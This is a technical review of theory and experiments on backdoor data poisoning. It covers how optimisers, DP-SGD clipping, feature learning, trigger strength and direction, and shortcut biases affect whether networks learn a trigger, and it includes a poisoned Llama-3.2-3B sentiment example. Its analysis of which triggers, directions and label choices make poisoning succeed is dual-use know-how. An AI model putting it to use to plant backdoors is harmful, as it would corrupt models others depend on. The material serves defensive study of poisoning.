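### What the optimiser does to a rare signal

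Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a signal that supplies 1% of the gradient causes 1% of the movement. Most language models, and the agents in the work by Ma and colleagues, are trained with Adam instead. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one weight's gradients are all a thousand times smaller than another's, the division cancels the difference.

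Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple example of why this matters. Suppose the total loss is a weighted sum of separate problems, each with its own weight w_k and frequency π_k. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the remaining error on problem k is

w_k(t) = (1 − ηπ_k)ᵗ w_k(0).

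With a learning rate of η = 1, gradient descent practically solves a problem with frequency 0.5 in ten steps, while a problem with frequency 0.001 still has 37% of its error after a thousand. A larger learning rate soon makes the frequent problems unstable. Kunstner and colleagues use sign descent as a simplified stand-in for Adam. It moves every weight by the same fixed amount, so it makes equal progress on both problems.

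They also proved a version of this for a softmax classifier in which each class has its own single input. The loss on class k, which has frequency π_k, falls as 1/(π_k t) under continuous-time gradient descent, but exponentially and at a rate that doesn't depend on π_k under continuous-time sign descent.

One of their experiments looks a lot like a backdoor. The dataset combined the ten classes of MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images each, and about 10,000 new classes with five images each. The images in each new class were copies of existing digits with a barcode added in the corner, so the network had to use a small added pattern to classify them. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. Every step used the full dataset, so gradient descent's slow progress cannot have come from batches that lacked a rare class.

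But a barcode class has a rare label, whereas a backdoor normally pairs a rare trigger with a common label. Kunstner and colleagues mention the possibility that rare input tokens slow gradient descent in a similar way, which would be the closer parallel. They also describe an exception in which all the samples are nearly perpendicular to one another. Gradient descent then fits rare and common classes equally fast, because fitting one sample doesn't help fit any other. The majority's advantage comes from samples that reinforce each other, as the clean samples in the worked example all do along μ.

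With sign descent, the trigger strength needed in that example depends on the size of the patch, not on the poison fraction. Suppose the class mean is spread evenly over 900 pixels, at 1/30 each, and a trigger of strength α covers k other pixels evenly. After one full-data step without noise, the class signal contributes 30 to the score and the trigger contributes α√k, both multiplied by the step size. To outweigh the class signal, a one-pixel trigger needs a strength above 30, while a 4 by 4 patch needs only 7.5. Plain gradient descent needs 9.9 at a poison fraction of 1% and about 100 at 0.01%, for a patch of any size. So sign descent helps with very rare triggers and broad ones, but at 1% it makes a one-pixel trigger harder to learn.

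Real Adam falls in between when the signal comes in bursts. Suppose a weight receives the same gradient G in a share p of the batches and nothing in the rest. Its average gradient is pG and its root-mean-square gradient is √p G, so Adam moves it at about √p of full speed, whereas plain gradient descent moves it at p of full speed. If 23% of batches contain poison, that is about 48% for Adam and 23% for gradient descent. If 1% do, it is about 10% and 1%. The estimate holds as long as the bursts recur well within Adam's averaging window.

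Under Adam, the gradient and the step are different vectors, so even when clean samples dominate the gradient, the trigger can have a larger share of the step than of the gradient. Ma and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam, but their theorem uses the plain step −ηg.

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, study a model that learns only how often each token occurs. The gradient for a token is its predicted frequency minus its true frequency, so gradient descent makes only tiny updates for a rare token. They prove that sign descent needs fewer steps than gradient descent when token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. There is still no corresponding proof for Adam.

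In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) trace much of the gap between Adam and SGD (gradient descent on batches) to step size in general. In a language model with 130 million weights, Adam's effective learning rates were 100 to 10,000 times those of SGD, which diverged if they raised its rate further. They put this down partly to spikes in the gradients and partly to very uneven gradients across output tokens. Clipping both let SGD use far larger learning rates. For a model with 7 billion weights, SGD's final loss was then about 2.3% above Adam's, compared with more than 50% without clipping.

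Rarity isn't necessary for the gap between Adam and SGD either. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov et al., 2026) found that Adam beat SGD on human DNA with a vocabulary of five almost equally common tokens, while a vision transformer trained on a large and very uneven set of image classes could do better with SGD. Across the paper's experiments, the advantage shifted from SGD to Adam as the batch size grew. Adam therefore won't necessarily learn a given rare trigger sooner than SGD.

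Few studies compare optimisers directly on backdoors, and they don't settle how much the choice matters. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that choosing SGD or Adam had only a minor influence when an attacker fine-tuned a backdoor into an image classifier, though Adam generally did better on the harder of two datasets. But Adam's learning rate was a hundred times smaller, chosen to keep the effective steps comparably small, which removes part of the difference between the optimisers. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), doubling Adam's learning rate changed the success rate of a BadNets attack by less than four percentage points on each of three networks. Both papers give success rates at the end of training, so an optimiser could change how long a network takes to learn a trigger by a large factor without changing those figures.

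### Clipping and noise

Clipping gradients is a way to test whether a backdoor depends on a few large gradients or on many that agree. To protect privacy, differentially private training (DP-SGD) limits what the model can learn from any one record. It shortens every per-sample gradient that exceeds a set length, called the clipping norm, and then adds random noise. Hong and colleagues proposed using DP-SGD against poisoning and called this "gradient shaping".

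Early in training, clipping each sample's gradient should do little to weaken a backdoor. A poisoned input with content of length 30 and a trigger of strength 15 has a length of 33.5, so cutting its gradient down to the length of a clean one removes only about a tenth. Later, when the clean gradients have shrunk, the poisoned ones are larger by comparison and clipping removes more of them. But clipping doesn't change their direction, so if they all point the same way, the attacker can make up for shorter gradients by adding more poisoned samples.

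Hong and colleagues found this pattern when they tested clipping against a different attack from the white-square backdoor. The attack added correctly labelled poisoned samples to a dataset of customer purchases to make a model misclassify one chosen test input. When the attacker added a single sample, the smallest clipping norm cut the attack's success rate on a linear classifier from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could add more samples, success stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, and the average number of samples needed rose from about 1 to about 5. Strong noise reduced this attacker's success to 7%, but the classifier lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

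*Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences and attacks interact, provides figures for an actual backdoor. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Poisoned reviews contained the meaningless word "cf" at a random position. A smaller privacy budget ε means stricter protection.

| Poisoned reviews (of 67,349) | Attack success, no defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
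|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The stricter setting reduced clean accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the looser one by at most 2. *Amulet* attributes the failure at 3,367 reviews to a gradient direction that many records share, which a limit on each record cannot contain. The numbers fit this alignment account well. If the poisoned gradients point in the same direction, ten times as many samples produce ten times the total gradient in that direction, while the amount of noise stays the same.

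They also fit a weaker explanation. The DP-SGD guarantee covers single records and loosens as a group of records grows, regardless of the group's gradients. *Amulet* also cites this bound, and the experiment did not measure the angles between the poisoned gradients. A control with the same number of mislabelled reviews but no shared trigger would help distinguish the two explanations.

Defending with DP-SGD may sometimes favour the trigger. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) found that DP-SGD generally reduced backdoors in image classifiers, by an amount that depended on the noise, the clipping norm and the optimiser. But with a small learning rate, heavy noise and a small clipping norm, the results suggested that the network barely learned the ordinary images and still retained the trigger, which is repetitive and striking. That reading is openly speculative.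 If it is right, the noise obscured the varied signal from the clean samples but not the uniform signal from the trigger, even though the clean samples far outnumbered the poisoned ones.

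## What do solvable models say about how strong and how frequent a trigger must be?

In the earlier example of one gradient step on a linear classifier, the trigger's strength had to grow as 1/√π as the fraction π of poisoned samples shrank. Other models can be solved at the end of training or throughout it, and the relation between strength and frequency changes once a model can adapt its internal features.

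### Fixed features and learned features

Write f(x; w) for a network's output with weights w, and w₀ for the weights at the start. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

This is called the lazy regime. The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) acts as a fixed list of features, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. Very wide networks can stay in this regime throughout training if their outputs are scaled suitably. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the weights move far enough to change the features. A neuron that began by responding to a random mixture of pixels may end up responding mainly to the trigger.

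A randomly initialized neuron is barely aligned with the trigger direction v. In d dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for an image of 784 pixels. In a lazy network, neurons stay close to their initial directions during training, while a feature-learning network can turn a neuron towards v.

### A neuron that detects the trigger

Seddik and Seddik compare the two regimes in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data consist of two Gaussian classes of equal size, with means μ and −μ. The attacker adds αv to a fraction π of the first class and relabels those samples as the second class, −1, so π = 0.01 means poisoning 0.5% of the training set.

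The classifier is a linear function plus one quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (q/2)(u·x)² + c,

where u is the direction to which the neuron responds and q sets the strength and sign of its response. Training minimises the squared error over an unlimited amount of data. In the lazy version q is zero, which leaves a linear classifier. In the feature-learning version u points along the trigger, with an adjustment for noise that differs between directions.

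Suppose that the noise has variance 1 in every direction and that v is perpendicular to μ. Without poison, training sets q to zero, because (u·x)² has the same distribution in both classes and so can't help to tell them apart. Poisoned samples change this. Their value of u·x is around α, so the squared feature is around α², compared with an average of 1 for clean samples, and all of them have the label −1. The best fit now has a negative q, which to first order in π is

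q ≈ −πα² (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)).

S is the distance from either class mean to the midpoint between the two means, in units of the noise. The poison activates a unit that detects the trigger.

A triggered test input multiplies q/2 by another α², so the neuron changes the input's score in proportion to πα⁴. The linear part of the classifier also learns the trigger, but its contribution is proportional only to πα², as in the one-step example. The neuron's contribution is α²/2 times as large. With S = 1.5, π = 0.001 and α = 5, the neuron lowers a triggered input's score by about 0.26 and the linear part by about 0.02. A typical input from the first class has a score of 0.69, so this attack still mostly fails, but a somewhat stronger trigger would flip the score's sign. On clean inputs the neuron changes the score by only about 0.01. Clean accuracy therefore hardly changes, and Seddik and Seddik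 prove that the change is of order π² in both regimes.

For a target attack success rate, let z be the matching point of the normal distribution (1.28 for 90%) and let κ = S(S + z)/(1 + 2S²). When π is small, the required strength is

- lazy: α = (1/T) · (2κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/2)
- feature learning: α = (1/T) · (4κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/4).

T converts the trigger's strength into units of the noise and equals 1 here. With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is about 93%, κ is 0.76, and a success rate of 90% requires these strengths:

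| π (share of one class) | Lazy | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 |

If the poison is a hundred times rarer, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the lazy regime and about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. These factors come from formulas that hold in the limit of very small π. At π = 0.01, solving the full equations leaves the required strength at 25 in the lazy regime but raises it from 6 to slightly under 8 with feature learning.

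In this example, no trigger succeeds more than about 98.5% of the time against either classifier, because the noise along μ occasionally puts a triggered input so far inside its true class that the trigger doesn't outweigh it. Feature learning only lowers the trigger strength needed to approach that limit.

Seddik and Seddik present the fourth-root law as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. But with a fixed trigger, both formulas require a fixed poisoned fraction π, so the number of poisoned documents must grow with the dataset.

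### Does the neuron find the trigger by itself?

The formulas take the neuron's direction u as given, so they don't show whether training would produce it. To test this, Seddik and Seddik also trained all the parameters together, including u, with Adam. The neuron turned towards the trigger, and its overlap with v reached 0.95 of the maximum for a trigger of strength 4 and 0.64 for one of strength 16. But they used π = 0.1, which is ten to a thousand times the fractions in the table. With much less poison, the neuron might take longer to turn or settle in a different direction.

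The quadratic neuron only has to align partially with the trigger to become the attacker's easier route: its overlap must exceed roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum. This threshold is 0.32 at π = 0.01 and 0.1 at π = 0.0001, so the feature can be less precise when poison is rarer.

Treating lazy learning as linear classification is a weaker point. It is nearly right for a single neuron frozen in a random direction. But a wide lazy network contains many randomly oriented quadratic neurons, and a weighted sum of their outputs can equal (v·x)² even though their directions stay fixed. With unlimited data, which the formulas assume, least squares would find that sum and produce the same detector as feature learning. The fourth root therefore comes from having a quadratic feature along v, and feature learning is one way to get it. With limited data the lazy network would do worse, because for 784 pixels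 it would have to estimate about 308,000 quadratic coefficients, while the feature learner has to find only one direction.

### The checks on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the exponents on three pairs of classes: 3 against 8 in MNIST, pullovers against coats in Fashion-MNIST, and ships against birds in CIFAR-10. They estimated the class means and the covariance from the images, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussians with those means and covariance, and searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. As π varied between 0.01 and 0.36, the required strength scaled as π to the power of about −1/4 for the quadratic neuron and about −1/2 for the linear classifier.

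This confirms the algebra for realistic means and covariances. It is weaker evidence about images, because the training points were synthetic, and no evidence about rare poison, because the smallest poison fraction was 1% of a class. In a separate comparison that is closer to practice, a neural network trained in the rich regime needed a smaller trigger than the same network trained in the lazy regime, at every poison fraction and on every dataset.

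The reported success rates also show a large gap, at least for weak triggers. At π = 0.01:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, rich / lazy | Success at α = 1, rich / lazy | Success at α = 5, rich / lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.99 / 0.42 |

In the theory, both regimes have the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST the lazy classifier's is 12 percentage points lower. The two classifiers evidently differ in more than their response to the trigger, and this may explain some of the gap in attack success.

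The lazy results for purely synthetic data don't match the formulas either. If those data use the same values as elsewhere in the paper, S = 1.5 and T = 1, the linear formula gives a success rate of about 0.14 at π = 0.01 and α = 5, while the paper reports 0.33. The feature-learning result, 0.70, matches the exact solution. So the direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is uncertain.

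### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

In these formulas, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* appears to reach the opposite conclusion for a similar model with two Gaussian classes, a trigger perpendicular to the class signal, and a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. In that model, the dimension of the data and the number of samples grow together, so sampling noise never averages out completely.

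The attacker in this analysis can choose any strength α for the training samples, but the trigger at test time has a fixed strength. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, can only be so large, whereas someone who edits training images can make the sticker in them as bright as they like. For the squared loss, the weight that the trained classifier gives to the trigger direction is

A α / (B + C α²),

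where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the penalty and the poison fraction. For a weak trigger the weight grows in proportion to α. It peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls roughly as 1/α. For small poison fractions the peak lies at a strength proportional to 1/√π, so rarer poison also moves the best training strength upwards.

The fall occurs because a stronger training trigger needs less weight. To give a poisoned training sample the attacker's label, the classifier has to raise the sample's score by a certain amount. That increase is the trigger's strength times its weight, so doubling the strength halves the weight needed. With logistic loss, the poisoned gradients also fade at large margins, and the penalty then keeps the weight small. The paper proves that the weight in that case falls at least as fast as log α/α, up to a constant. With a smaller weight, a test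 trigger of fixed strength raises the score less, so the attack gets weaker.

Clean accuracy also rises with the trigger strength α. When the trigger is faint, poisoned samples look like mislabelled members of their true class, and fitting them makes the classifier lose some of its class signal. A strong trigger makes the poisoned samples easy to separate, so the classifier can fit them without this loss.

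Both effects also appeared in a deep network, a ResNet-18 image classifier trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the corner, and the poison fraction was 5%. The experiment tested twenty training strengths from 0 to 1.5, kept the test strength at 0.5, and averaged 25 runs per setting. As training strength increased, attack success rose to a peak and then declined, while clean accuracy increased.

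The two papers are consistent, because Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. In their linear classifier, the weight on the trigger has the same form, Aα/(B + Cα²). Multiplying it by a test strength of α gives Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises to a plateau as α grows. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, the weight peaks at a training strength of about 14. At a test strength of 14, the success rate is about 62% after training at 14 and about 16% after training at 100. Training and testing at 100 gives about 98%.

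The quadratic neuron behaves similarly. Its coefficient q peaks at α = (4/π)^(1/4), which is 4.5 at π = 0.01, and falls as 1/α² for very strong triggers. So even with feature learning, training on too strong a trigger makes a faint one less effective at test time.

### Cheap directions

Because of the factor 1/T, the required trigger strength depends on the trigger's direction v. Here T = √(v·Σ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the data within a class. If v is an eigenvector of Σ and the data have standard deviation σ along it, then T = 1/σ, so the required strength is proportional to σ. A trigger along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 can be a hundred times weaker than one along a direction with a standard deviation of 10.

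Seddik and Seddik's formula shows that directions of large variance are harder for the attacker, although they write the opposite in their text. Their image experiments put the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, so they tested the hardest direction for the attacker.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves a result consistent with the formula. For the squared loss, at any fixed trigger strength, the trained classifier gives the trigger the most weight when v is the direction in which the data vary least. Triggers along low-variance directions were also the most effective in the ResNet-18 runs.

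*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion earlier, without assuming a particular classifier. It bounds a poisoned model's error on clean and on triggered inputs, and both bounds depend on how much clean data lies where the triggered data end up. If the clean and triggered data overlap, no model can give the true label on one and the attacker's label on the other. For Gaussian data, a trigger of a given length therefore works best in the direction of smallest variance, along which the clean data thin out fastest.

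Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if, as the sample size n grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as an honestly trained model's errors on clean data. The density of a Gaussian at distance s from its mean falls as exp(−s²/2σ²), so keeping the overlap between clean and triggered inputs below a power of 1/n requires a trigger of length proportional to √(ln n). Going from a thousand samples to a million increases that length by only about 41%. If clean data don't vary at all along some direction, as in the dark corner of the handwritten digits, any trigger along it succeeds, however faint. In their experiments, with 5% poison and a small patch in the corner, raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30 (out of 255) increased the share of triggered inputs given the attacker's label from 0.72 to 0.99 on MNIST and from 0.51 to 0.99 on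 CIFAR-10.

These results hold for a fixed poison fraction π. The bound for triggered inputs contains the factor 1/π, so it becomes very loose when poison is rare. Wang and colleagues do not determine when an attack can succeed if π shrinks to zero.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, approach the question through the weight that poisoned samples get in the loss. They raise this weight gradually from 0 to 1, work out the best classifier at each value, and plot its loss on triggered test inputs. The slope of the curve at zero is

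−g_test · H⁻¹ · g_poison,

where g_test and g_poison are the summed gradients on triggered test samples and on poisoned training samples, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. Gradient alignment thus appears in the formula, but the inverse Hessian reweights every direction. In a linear classifier the Hessian is large along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and so the inverse favours directions in which they vary little.

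The slope became steeper with more poisoned samples, a larger or more visible trigger, or a more flexible model. With strong enough regularisation, some classifiers resisted the backdoor and kept high accuracy on clean data. Cinà and colleagues argue that this happens because a backdoor makes the decision function more complex, and strong regularisation prevents that added complexity. Each point on the curve is a fully trained classifier, and the horizontal axis shows how much weight the poisoned samples get, so the steep slope that they describe as fast learning doesn't measure how quickly a network learns the backdoor during training.

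### From final weights to the course of training

The analyses of the quadratic neuron and the penalised linear classifier also cannot prove that a model learns a backdoor early. Both solve for the weights that minimise the loss, and those weights are the same whether the model learned the trigger in the first steps or the last.

For the linear classifier with squared loss and equal noise in all directions, gradient descent approaches the final weight along each direction at a rate given by the average squared input in that direction. This rate is about 1 + S² along the class signal and 1 + πα²/2 along the trigger. With S = 1.5, the class rate is 3.25. At π = 0.01, a trigger of strength 25 has a rate of 4.1, so the classifier learns it slightly faster than the classes. A trigger of strength 14 has a rate of 2, so the classifier learns it more slowly. If a trigger eventually reaches a 90%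 success rate, this model learns it at about the same pace as the clean task.

Low-variance directions also have no advantage in the first step, when the trigger's weight grows by an amount proportional to πα regardless of the data's variance along v. The variance matters later, because a large weight along v increases the loss on clean samples that have a component in that direction. When the variance is small, the weight can keep growing for longer. The direction in which the weakest trigger suffices at the end of training is therefore not necessarily the one the classifier learns first.

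### A race between trigger and features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) tracks the weights through training. In its model, an input consists of P separate patches. One patch contains a useful feature, which is one of K perpendicular vectors of equal length, with a plus or minus sign that gives the label. Another contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The attacker replaces one of the weak-noise patches with the trigger v and changes the label to the target label.

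The network applies the same filters to every patch, passes each result through an activation function that is cubic near zero and linear further out, and adds up the outputs. Gradient descent on the full dataset trains the filters with logistic loss, starting from small random values.

The network therefore has to learn the clean task as K separate features, each of which occurs in only 1/K of the samples. With 1% poison and ten features, the trigger occurs in 1% of samples and each feature in about 10%. The trigger is then only about ten times rarer than any one feature, even though clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1.

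Let g be the dot product of a filter with a patch p, where p is either a feature or the trigger. Early in training, leaving out constant factors,

dg/dt ≈ (share of samples containing p) × ‖p‖² × g².

The factor g² is the slope of the cubic activation. It makes growth slow at first and then very fast, so that g reaches a size of about 1 after a time of 1/(share × ‖p‖² × g(0)). The starting value g(0) is about σ₀‖p‖, where σ₀ is the scale of the random starting weights. This gives

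- time to learn the features: K / (σ₀‖u‖³)
- time to learn the trigger: 1 / (π σ₀‖v‖³),

where u is any one of the features and π is now the poisoned share of the whole training set. The network learns the trigger first if (‖v‖/‖u‖)³ is much larger than 1/(πK). With ten features and 1% poison, the two times are equal when the trigger is about 2.2 times as long as a feature. At four times the length, the network learns it about six times sooner. With 0.01% poison the break-even length is 10. This is yet another exponent, −1/3, but it describes when the network learns the trigger, while the exponents of −1/2 and −1/4 describe whether the attack works in the end. The cube also depends on the activation function. With a constant slope in place of the cubic one, the time would depend on the square of the length.

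The formal theorem has a somewhat stricter condition, which is that π‖v‖² must be much larger than 1/K when features have length 1. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as the patches get larger, the attack success rate stays high once the network has learned the trigger, and clean accuracy becomes high only later. Learning the features takes about as long as it does without poison, and a network trained only on clean data has a low attack success rate. This is the only analysis in this section that proves the network learns the backdoor before the clean task.

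The theorem requires the trigger to be perpendicular to every feature, the poison fraction to be small, and each patch to have far more than (nP²K)² dimensions, where n is the number of samples, P the number of patches and K the number of features. With 1,000 samples, three patches and two features, (nP²K)² is more than 300 million, whereas a colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 dimensions. The theorem also describes behaviour in a limit and leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give the threshold for any actual network.

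In this model, the trigger patch is identical in every poisoned sample, so near the start of training it contributes nearly the same vector to each of their gradients, with a length proportional to ‖v‖³. A trigger twice as long as a feature contributes eight times as much gradient. If the samples had only a trigger patch and a feature patch, the gradients of two poisoned samples with different features would have a cosine of about 0.98. But the theorem also requires the trigger to be no longer than the patch of strong noise, up to a constant factor. That patch can contribute just as much gradient, in a different direction for every sample. As in the linear example, individual gradients may therefore agree only moderately, and the shared direction emerges when many of them are added up. The direction also shifts during training, because filters that start with a larger overlap with v grow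 faster than the others.

### The convolutional theory against real networks

Li and Liu trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to tell 0s from 5s in MNIST, and ResNet-18 to tell airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. They recorded the epoch after which the attack success rate stayed above 95%. With the patch trigger of Gu and colleagues on MNIST, they found:

| Training images | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
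|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | not within 80 epochs | not within 80 epochs |
| 4,000 | 26 | 19 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 13 |
| 8,000 | 14 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 9 |

They conclude that a larger training set can be attacked with a smaller poison fraction. Much of this may be due to longer training, though, since an epoch on a larger dataset contains more steps if the batch size is the same. At 5% poison, the network had processed between 104,000 and 144,000 images by the listed epoch in all four successful runs. Training length doesn't explain everything, because the runs with 2,000 training images failed even after the network had processed 160,000 images. Those runs contained only 100 or 200 poisoned images, which may have been too few for the network to learn a trigger that worked on new images.

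The theory predicts the direction of the other effects correctly but overstates their size. According to the formula, raising the poison fraction from 2% to 10% should make the network learn the trigger five times as fast. With 10,000 MNIST images, the recorded epoch fell from 18 to 9, so learning was only twice as fast. Doubling the trigger's length should make learning eight times as fast. When Li and Liu doubled it by blending the patch into the image at full strength instead of half strength, the epoch fell from 25 to 13 on MNIST and from 5 to 3 on CIFAR-10. At quarter strength, the attack on MNIST succeeded less than 1% of the time. The criterion accounts for some of the mismatch, since a single late dip below 95% postpones the recorded epoch.

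These epoch counts also don't show whether the network learned the trigger before the clean task, because Li and Liu report clean accuracy only at the end of training. A network that needs 13 epochs to learn the trigger could have learned to separate 0s from 5s well before then. Li and Liu's loss curves for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison are more informative, because the training loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five epochs. Over the same period, the average gradient was also longer on triggered test images than on clean ones. This order matches the theorem's prediction even though the network is far from satisfying its assumptions, but 5% is a high poison fraction for a stealthy attack.

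## Why do networks learn shortcut features before other features?

Li and Liu's proof depends on the trigger being considerably stronger than the features of the clean task. Research on shortcut features suggests other reasons a network might learn one pattern before another. A shortcut feature is an easily learned input pattern that predicts the label in training but isn't what the task is about. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) repeat a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can get every position right by following the arrows, and it will usually do that instead of learning chess.

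A trigger is as simple as those arrows, but it is much rarer than the shortcuts that most of this theory describes. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the usual case, in which the core features (those the task is about) predict the training labels perfectly and a spurious feature predicts them imperfectly. In photos of water birds, for example, most backgrounds show water. A network that uses only the background classifies most birds correctly, whereas a network that uses only a trigger has no information about the samples without one, which might be 99% of them.

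### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. This definition does not refer to training. A linear feature needs one piece, because the two classes lie on either side of a threshold. In a "k-slab" feature, the classes alternate in k bands, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

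"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a network with one hidden layer relies much more on a linear feature than on an equally predictive 3-slab feature. Each input in the paper's model contains both features and noise, and either feature alone determines the label. After a constant number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the 3-slab feature by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Much of this difference comes from the first gradient step. The 3-slab feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so if −1 and 1 are equally common, it averages zero in both classes and has no linear correlation with the label.

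Larger networks showed the same preference. Shah and colleagues stacked MNIST digits on top of CIFAR-10 photos. Images in one class had a zero above a car, and images in the other had a one above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, and shuffling the photos between images didn't change their predictions. In another dataset, a linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while several 7-slab features could each predict all of them. The networks used the linear feature and classified about 95% of test samples correctly. When that feature was removed, they learned the 7-slab features and classified 100% correctly.

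A trigger is simple in this sense, since one threshold along v separates triggered inputs from clean ones. But even the weakest linear feature in these experiments was informative in 90% of the samples. A network can't ignore the clean task in favour of a trigger that appears in 1% of samples. The early advantage of a feature with a linear effect still carries over, and for a trigger it is proportional to πα, as in the one-step example.

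Later work has confirmed the bias in other architectures but found that it depends on the optimiser. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study of transformers, the architecture behind language models, which found the bias so strong that it is possible to construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from. Shah and colleagues saw the bias with several optimisers, but in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with SGD relied heavily on a simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the complex core feature. For a backdoor, this could counteract Adam's tendency to speed up the learning of rare signals.

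### Gradient starvation

If the first feature a network learns is enough to classify a sample confidently, that sample then contributes little to the gradient, so its other features get little training signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) calls this gradient starvation.

In their model, every sample of a class contains a common feature, and a fraction p also contains a rare one. Neither occurs in the other class. Let A and B be a hidden neuron's responses to the common and the rare feature, and z its output weight. Then

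dA/dt = p z / (1 + e^(z(A+B))) + (1 − p) z / (1 + e^(zA))

dB/dt = p z / (1 + e^(z(A+B))).

Every sample contributes a gradient to the common feature, but only samples that contain both features contribute one to the rare feature. As A grows, the exponential in the equation for B grows too, so B nearly stops growing. If B starts below pA, it stays below pA. When the network is 99.99% confident on the common feature, its confidence on the rare feature alone is at most 72% for p = 0.1 and 52% for p = 0.01, where 50% is chance.

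This starvation can hold back a rare trigger when an attacker adds it to correctly labelled images of the target class, because both features then point to the same label, as the model assumes. False labels protect the trigger from starvation. The class feature then lowers the score of the assigned label, so the exponent for the poisoned samples becomes z(B − A). At zA = 4 and B = 0, a falsely labelled sample contributes about 55 times as much to the gradient as a correctly labelled one.

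In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) report results that fit this explanation. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured a network's accuracy on triggered test images, which would be about 10% if the attack always worked. Accuracy was 13% and 11% under two attacks with false labels, but 72% under an attack with correct labels. It was 42% under another attack with correct labels, which first perturbs the images to make their ordinary features harder to use. Labels aren't the only influence, though. When only 1.5% of the data was poisoned, accuracy under the two attacks with false labels was 20% and 50%.

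Pezeshki and colleagues generalised the idea for networks in the lazy regime. They take the gradient of the network's output on each training sample at the start of training, multiply it by the sample's label, +1 or −1, and stack the results into a matrix. The matrix's singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, gives the features. Each feature is a direction in weight space, like u_b. Its strength s is a singular value, and the entries of U measure how much of the feature each sample contains.

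In the case of two features and two groups of samples, each group mostly contains one feature and a little of the other, by an amount δ. Let aᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)) be the remaining gradient factor of group i, where mᵢ is the group's margin. With a penalty c on large weights, the network's final responses to the two features are

z₁ = (s₁²/c)(√(1 − δ²) a₁ + δ a₂)

z₂ = (s₂²/c)(−δ a₁ + √(1 − δ²) a₂),

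and the margins are m₁ = √(1 − δ²) z₁ − δ z₂ and m₂ = δ z₁ + √(1 − δ²) z₂. A stronger feature 1 raises z₁, which raises the margin of group 2 through the term δz₁. That lowers a₂, and with it z₂. Pezeshki and colleagues proved, for small δ and s₁ > s₂, that z₂ falls as s₁² rises, and this is their definition of starvation.

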